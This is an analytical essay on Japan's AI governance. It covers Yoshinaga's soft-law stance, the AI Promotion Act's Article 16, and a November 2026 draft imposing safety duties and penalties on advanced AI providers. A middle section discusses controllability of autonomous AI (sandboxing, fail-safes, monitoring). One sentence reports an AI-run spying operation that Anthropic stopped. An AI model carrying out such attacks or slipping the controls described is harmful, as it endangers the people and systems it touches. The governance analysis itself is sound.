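Automated driving is an intermediate case. The amended Road Traffic Act allows Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without a person ready to take over, but only under certain conditions, which can include limits on where they run. Because the amendment can control how companies use the vehicles as well as permit them, it supports Yoshinaga's claim better than the copyright amendment does, though how well depends on how strict the conditions are.

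Only some of the five examples support the conclusion that hard law provides the safeguards. Yoshinaga could fairly answer that permissive reforms belong in a hybrid system, since she aims to encourage innovation as well as manage risk. In that case, though, more AI-related amendments don't necessarily mean that people are better protected. None of the five examples deals specifically with biased hiring or lending, where companies also have less reason to fear for their reputation.

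Her 2024 argument that existing laws already cover many AI risks may be a better defence. General rules on liability, for instance, can apply to an AI system without amendment. The March minutes mention a draft guide on applying civil liability to the use of AI, which opened for public comment in February 2026. If courts hold companies liable for harm, the threat of paying damages could protect people in sectors with no special law. This protection usually comes after the harm, and only if the victim can prove what happened.

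### Gradual convergence between countries

Yoshinaga thinks binding global rules are unlikely because countries differ too much in their legal traditions, institutions and technology. She favours "incremental convergence", in which governments agree on broad principles, learn from one another, and gradually bring their rules closer together while keeping control of their own laws.

The Hiroshima AI Process is her main example. Its code of conduct expands on eleven principles. It asks developers to test systems before release for risks such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, to publish what the systems can and cannot do, and to share information about incidents. A further set of principles for everyone involved with AI adds a twelfth, on trustworthy use and digital literacy. A "Friends Group" of supporting countries and regions grew from 53 members in June 2024 to 58 by October 2025.

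The Hiroshima process has also influenced Japan's own guidelines. Earlier versions addressed its principles to businesses involved with advanced AI systems. In version 1.2, the ministries replaced these with the principles for all AI actors, who are to apply them where "relevant and appropriate". A retailer that uses an AI chatbot can now refer to the same international principles as the company that built the model, though the retailer will have much less to do to follow them.

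Japan's approach also shows signs of converging with the EU's, though faster in content than in legal force. Clifford Chance finds that many of the requests in the December guidelines resemble the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of high-risk systems, such as managing risks and informing users. A Japanese company that follows the guidelines would therefore have done some of the preparation for the European market, but it would still have to meet the EU's binding requirements.

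Agreements on principles are also easy to abandon. In March 2026 a member of METI's committee questioned whether the guidelines' list of foreign documents should still include the American *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, since it was no longer in effect under President Trump. Yoshinaga writes in her 2024 essay that the countries that lead in AI technology have the power to make rules, and that those that fall behind will have other countries' rules forced on them. If she is right, the convergence of countries' rules will depend on who builds the most advanced systems as well as on shared principles, and many members of the Friends Group will have little say in it.

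## Weaknesses she sees and when she would accept stricter law

In her 2025 commentary, Yoshinaga says the main weakness of the approach she defends is that it "rests on the premise of trust and voluntary compliance". She writes that the government may need stronger regulation if soft law can't ensure that companies develop and use AI responsibly, but she doesn't describe what that regulation would contain.

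Totaro, a researcher at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, lists more specific limits in a paper for an August 2026 conference, *Agile Governance and Artificial Intelligence*. They are the AI Promotion Act's selective scope, its few enforceable duties, and continuing problems with accountability and legal certainty. Legal certainty matters for Yoshinaga's argument because unclear rules, too, could deter cautious companies. In her 2024 essay she mentions that the EU sees legal certainty as a benefit of its AI Act, but she doesn't weigh this against the flexibility of guidelines.

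### Her conditions for binding rules

In the same essay, Yoshinaga names four situations that would call for binding rules. She writes that regulation "will be necessary" for military use, government use, and a move to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. She doesn't require harm to have happened first in these three cases. In the fourth, regulation would be "unavoidable" because companies had stopped following the AI Guidelines for Business and harmed people and society.

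As she words it, the fourth condition requires both disregard for the guidelines and actual harm. Her 2025 version is broader, because the government could act as soon as it concluded that soft law wasn't working. That better suits risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, where the first serious incident could be very damaging. But the 2025 version also commits her to less, because she writes only that the government "may need" to act.

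Yoshinaga doesn't explain why she singles out government and military use, but it may be because the pressures she relies on elsewhere are weaker there. A bank with a bad reputation loses customers, but people can't choose another tax office, and military secrecy can hide failures from the public.

The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which the Cabinet adopted in July, reports that 180,000 government employees are using AI and have access to a generative AI service called GENAI. The plan promises rules for public bodies that introduce AI agents, but doesn't specify whether they will be legally binding. Its governance section commits Japan to taking part in international discussions on military AI.

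The AGI condition is the hardest to apply. Yoshinaga warns against confusing today's general-purpose models with AGI, which she sees as a later step. But she also calls the EU's rules for general-purpose models a useful reference for Japan. These rules require providers of the riskiest models to evaluate and secure them, test how they respond to attacks, and report serious incidents. She leaves open whether Japan should put similar duties into law before AGI arrives.

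### Her case for controllability

In 2025 Yoshinaga suggested reviving the principle of controllability from MIC's 2017 draft guidelines, because AI systems are becoming more autonomous.

Her conference paper, *Controllability as a Core Principle for AGI Governance and Safety*, makes the stronger claim that controllability should be the primary focus of AGI governance, according to the abstract on Keio University's website. A note describes the research as preliminary and intended as a basis for discussion, so the paper is best read as a proposal.

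The paper uses "AGI" for systems that are much more autonomous than current ones. Yoshinaga argues that transparency, explainability and accountability are not enough for AGI because such systems are too complex for people to fully understand or control. For example, the operator of an AI system that manages a power grid might publish how the system was trained and accept responsibility for any blackout, but neither would help an engineer stop the system when it started to fail.

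This argument seems to contradict itself if controllability means full control, since people can't fully control such systems. A more practical reading is that people can limit what a system does without understanding how it reaches its decisions. Some of the technical measures the abstract mentions work this way. Sandboxing confines a system to a closed environment, and a fail-safe puts it into a safe state when something goes wrong. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, is more demanding because someone must first specify precisely what the system may do.

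Yoshinaga also proposes four institutional measures:

- business continuity planning
- continuous monitoring
- AI ethics boards
- audits at several levels

Continuity planning supports control directly, because a hospital can only switch off a faulty system if it has another way to treat its patients. The value of ethics boards and audits depends more on their powers, since a board that can only advise can't stop a product launch. The abstract calls for regulation alongside these measures, but doesn't specify which should be compulsory or who should do the audits.

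Japan's soft law already covers part of this list. The December 2025 guidelines recommend that companies prepare continuity plans and involve senior managers in monitoring, according to One Asia Lawyers. Version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business also advises companies to restrict what AI agents can do. Reviving the soft 2017 wording on controllability, which Yoshinaga quotes, would therefore add little, but a duty to keep a working means of stopping the system would add more.

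The government has also revived the idea under other names. In the July 2026 plan, the Cabinet calls for technical standards for building control functions into the design of AI models, and for evaluations based on those standards.

### What her conditions leave open

Yoshinaga doesn't say how many companies would have to ignore the guidelines, or how serious the harm would have to be, before regulation became unavoidable. A simple compliance rate wouldn't reflect the severity of the harm, because one reckless developer of a very capable model could do more damage than hundreds of small companies that never read the guidelines.

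She also doesn't say who would measure compliance. MIC's survey covered only awareness and use. Because each company chooses its own measures, two banks could treat loan applicants very differently and both claim to comply. Checking their claims would require an outside body with access to the banks' records.

Meanwhile, people harmed by AI must rely on existing law. On 9 April 2026 METI published the first full version of its guidance on civil liability for AI use. According to One Asia Lawyers, it explains how current law applies when AI causes damage to a third party. METI distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that they rely on or that replaces them. A loan score that a bank employee weighs with other evidence would seem to belong to the first type, and an automatic refusal to the second. In the first case a court might look mainly at the employee's judgment, and in the second at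 the bank's decision to trust the system.

The guidance could make the outcome of a claim easier to predict, but it interprets existing law and doesn't create new rights. People would still have to sue, which even well-organised claimants seldom do. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in May 2026, says Japan has a thin record of copyright holders enforcing their rights against AI through litigation.

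In the July plan, the Cabinet promised to expand public advice services for people harmed by AI, help companies set up complaints procedures, and keep studying who should be responsible when AI causes damage. A new government panel held its first meeting on 24 November, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported. One of the panel's two main subjects is who bears responsibility for contracts that AI agents make, for example when an agent places an order that exceeds its user's budget. The panel plans to settle its basic approach to regulation by the end of 2026.

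### The powers the government already has

Article 16, the state's main tool under the AI Promotion Act, requires the government to gather information about AI, analyse cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. The government must then give companies and others guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures". The law firm One Asia Lawyers stresses that the Act obliges the government to take these measures rather than merely allowing it to. The firm also cites press reports that officials may publish a company's name in some cases. This would draw on companies' fear for their reputation, which Yoshinaga considers powerful.

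The government holds that these powers also apply to foreign companies. In April 2025 the responsible minister told the Diet that the Act applies to companies abroad if they do business with people or companies in Japan.

Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions also requires the government to review how the Act is working in light of international and social changes, and to take any measures it considers necessary. Like Yoshinaga's conditions, the article does not specify a level of harm or non-compliance that would require a change.

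When the Diet considered the bill, the cabinet committees of both houses added nonbinding resolutions asking the government to consider regulation if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, with stricter rules for greater risks. They also asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid overburdening companies during investigations. Yoshinaga's fourth condition differs because it concerns companies that ignore guidance already covering their conduct.

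The ruling Liberal Democratic Party says that requests from the party or the government led to some improvement after a foreign company's video generator produced material resembling well-known Japanese works. This supports Yoshinaga's view that companies respond to officials even without a legal order, although the party is judging its own intervention. Its white paper doesn't say whether the government made its requests under Article 16.

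Officials have used Article 16 in one confirmed case, which is less favourable to her position. In an outline dated 18 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group wrote that the government had carried out investigations under the article and that some companies had not cooperated. 日本時事新聞 notes that the group named neither the companies nor the investigations.

The refusals directly test voluntary compliance, because Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with government measures. Without numbers, they don't contradict Yoshinaga's claim that most companies will try to follow guidelines, but they show that a few companies can prevent the government from learning what it wants to know. The current Act offers little remedy, since a company that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can expect only more guidance and advice.

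### How the party and the Cabinet moved towards stricter rules

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had anticipated this problem. In its May white paper, it asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for "bad-faith operators" that ignore requests under Article 16. It was particularly concerned that Japan might have less information in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China, because their governments have broader powers.

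The party also rejected the usual practice of starting work on a law only after a serious accident. It wanted lawmakers to review and update binding law continuously, and called this "Responsible Agile Governance". Yoshinaga uses the idea of agility mainly to defend guidelines, but the party extended it to statutes. It therefore went further than her 2024 position, which was to accept stricter law only after companies had caused harm.

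Recent cyber threats help explain the party's urgency. In its white paper, the party cites the AI company Anthropic's announcement in November 2025 that it had stopped a spying operation in which AI carried out most of the attack. It also cites Anthropic's model Mythos, which could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. Waiting for harm is a poor strategy when an attack could spread faster than lawmakers can respond.

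The Cabinet was more cautious in July, when it adopted "responsible agile governance" in the second Basic Plan and promised to use Article 16 more quickly and to keep reviewing the system, including the Act. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters is to collect information about incidents and encourage ministries to review their own rules. The Cabinet also plans to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, the public body that evaluates AI models, and to revise the Basic Plan every year in principle.

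The plan partly answers the question of who should judge whether soft law is working. It would give ministries better information and regular occasions to act on it. But the Cabinet set no threshold for action, and the ministries would be reviewing their own guidelines.

### The draft amendment of November 2026

The review produced a proposal for binding rules within months. The working group first met on 28 October. On 11 November its secretariat presented a draft that would impose safety duties on providers of advanced AI, require reports to the government, and allow orders backed by penalties, as described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). The outline of 18 November added a larger role for the AI Safety Institute. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill to amend the Act, and the government intends to submit the bill to the Diet, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan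 to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

The working group kept much of the approach that Yoshinaga defends. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the outline, the group considers it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and leaves most risks to existing laws and guidelines. The new duties would cover AI capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm, for example through cyberattacks, terrorism or unexpected behaviour. They would apply to foreign services used to a certain extent in Japan. The group set no numerical threshold for capability, whereas the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 computing operations.

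Companies would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer government requests for information. The group recommends "indirect" penalties, under which a company would not be punished immediately for neglecting safety but could be if it then disobeyed an order or failed to report. In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) gives maximum penalties of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that disobey orders and a year in prison for individuals. The November outline contained no figures.

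This design fits Yoshinaga's 2025 warning that stronger measures may be needed if soft law fails, and it resembles the EU duties for general-purpose models that she recommended as a reference. It fits her 2024 conditions less well, because the working group based its case on growing risks and the government's difficulty in obtaining information. It didn't claim that companies had generally abandoned the guidelines.

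The proposal also gives some evidence on whether binding rules would frighten developers, as Yoshinaga feared in 2024. The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers. Google asked the government to avoid rigid rules and duties that apply before a product's release. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, wanted protection for trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign competitors.

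None of these three positions amounts to a threat to stop developing AI. But Yoshinaga's warning was about a sudden, comprehensive law, and this law would be narrow. Large international developers are also a poor guide to how cautious Japanese companies would react, because many of these developers already have to comply with binding rules in California and the EU. The group took some account of smaller companies by warning against imposing the same duties on those that only build another company's AI into their services.

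Anthropic also proposed that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process should count towards the new legal duty to report, an idea the Diet committees had already supported in 2025. Companies would then have a legal reason to take part in a scheme that began as voluntary. This would be a practical form of the gradual convergence that Yoshinaga favours, though Japan would back it with penalties.

The narrow scope leaves some people with only the guidelines and existing law to protect them. This would include applicants assessed by a bank's loan-scoring system if, as is probable, the system falls below the capability threshold. The group is also considering an exemption for specialised, low-risk services.
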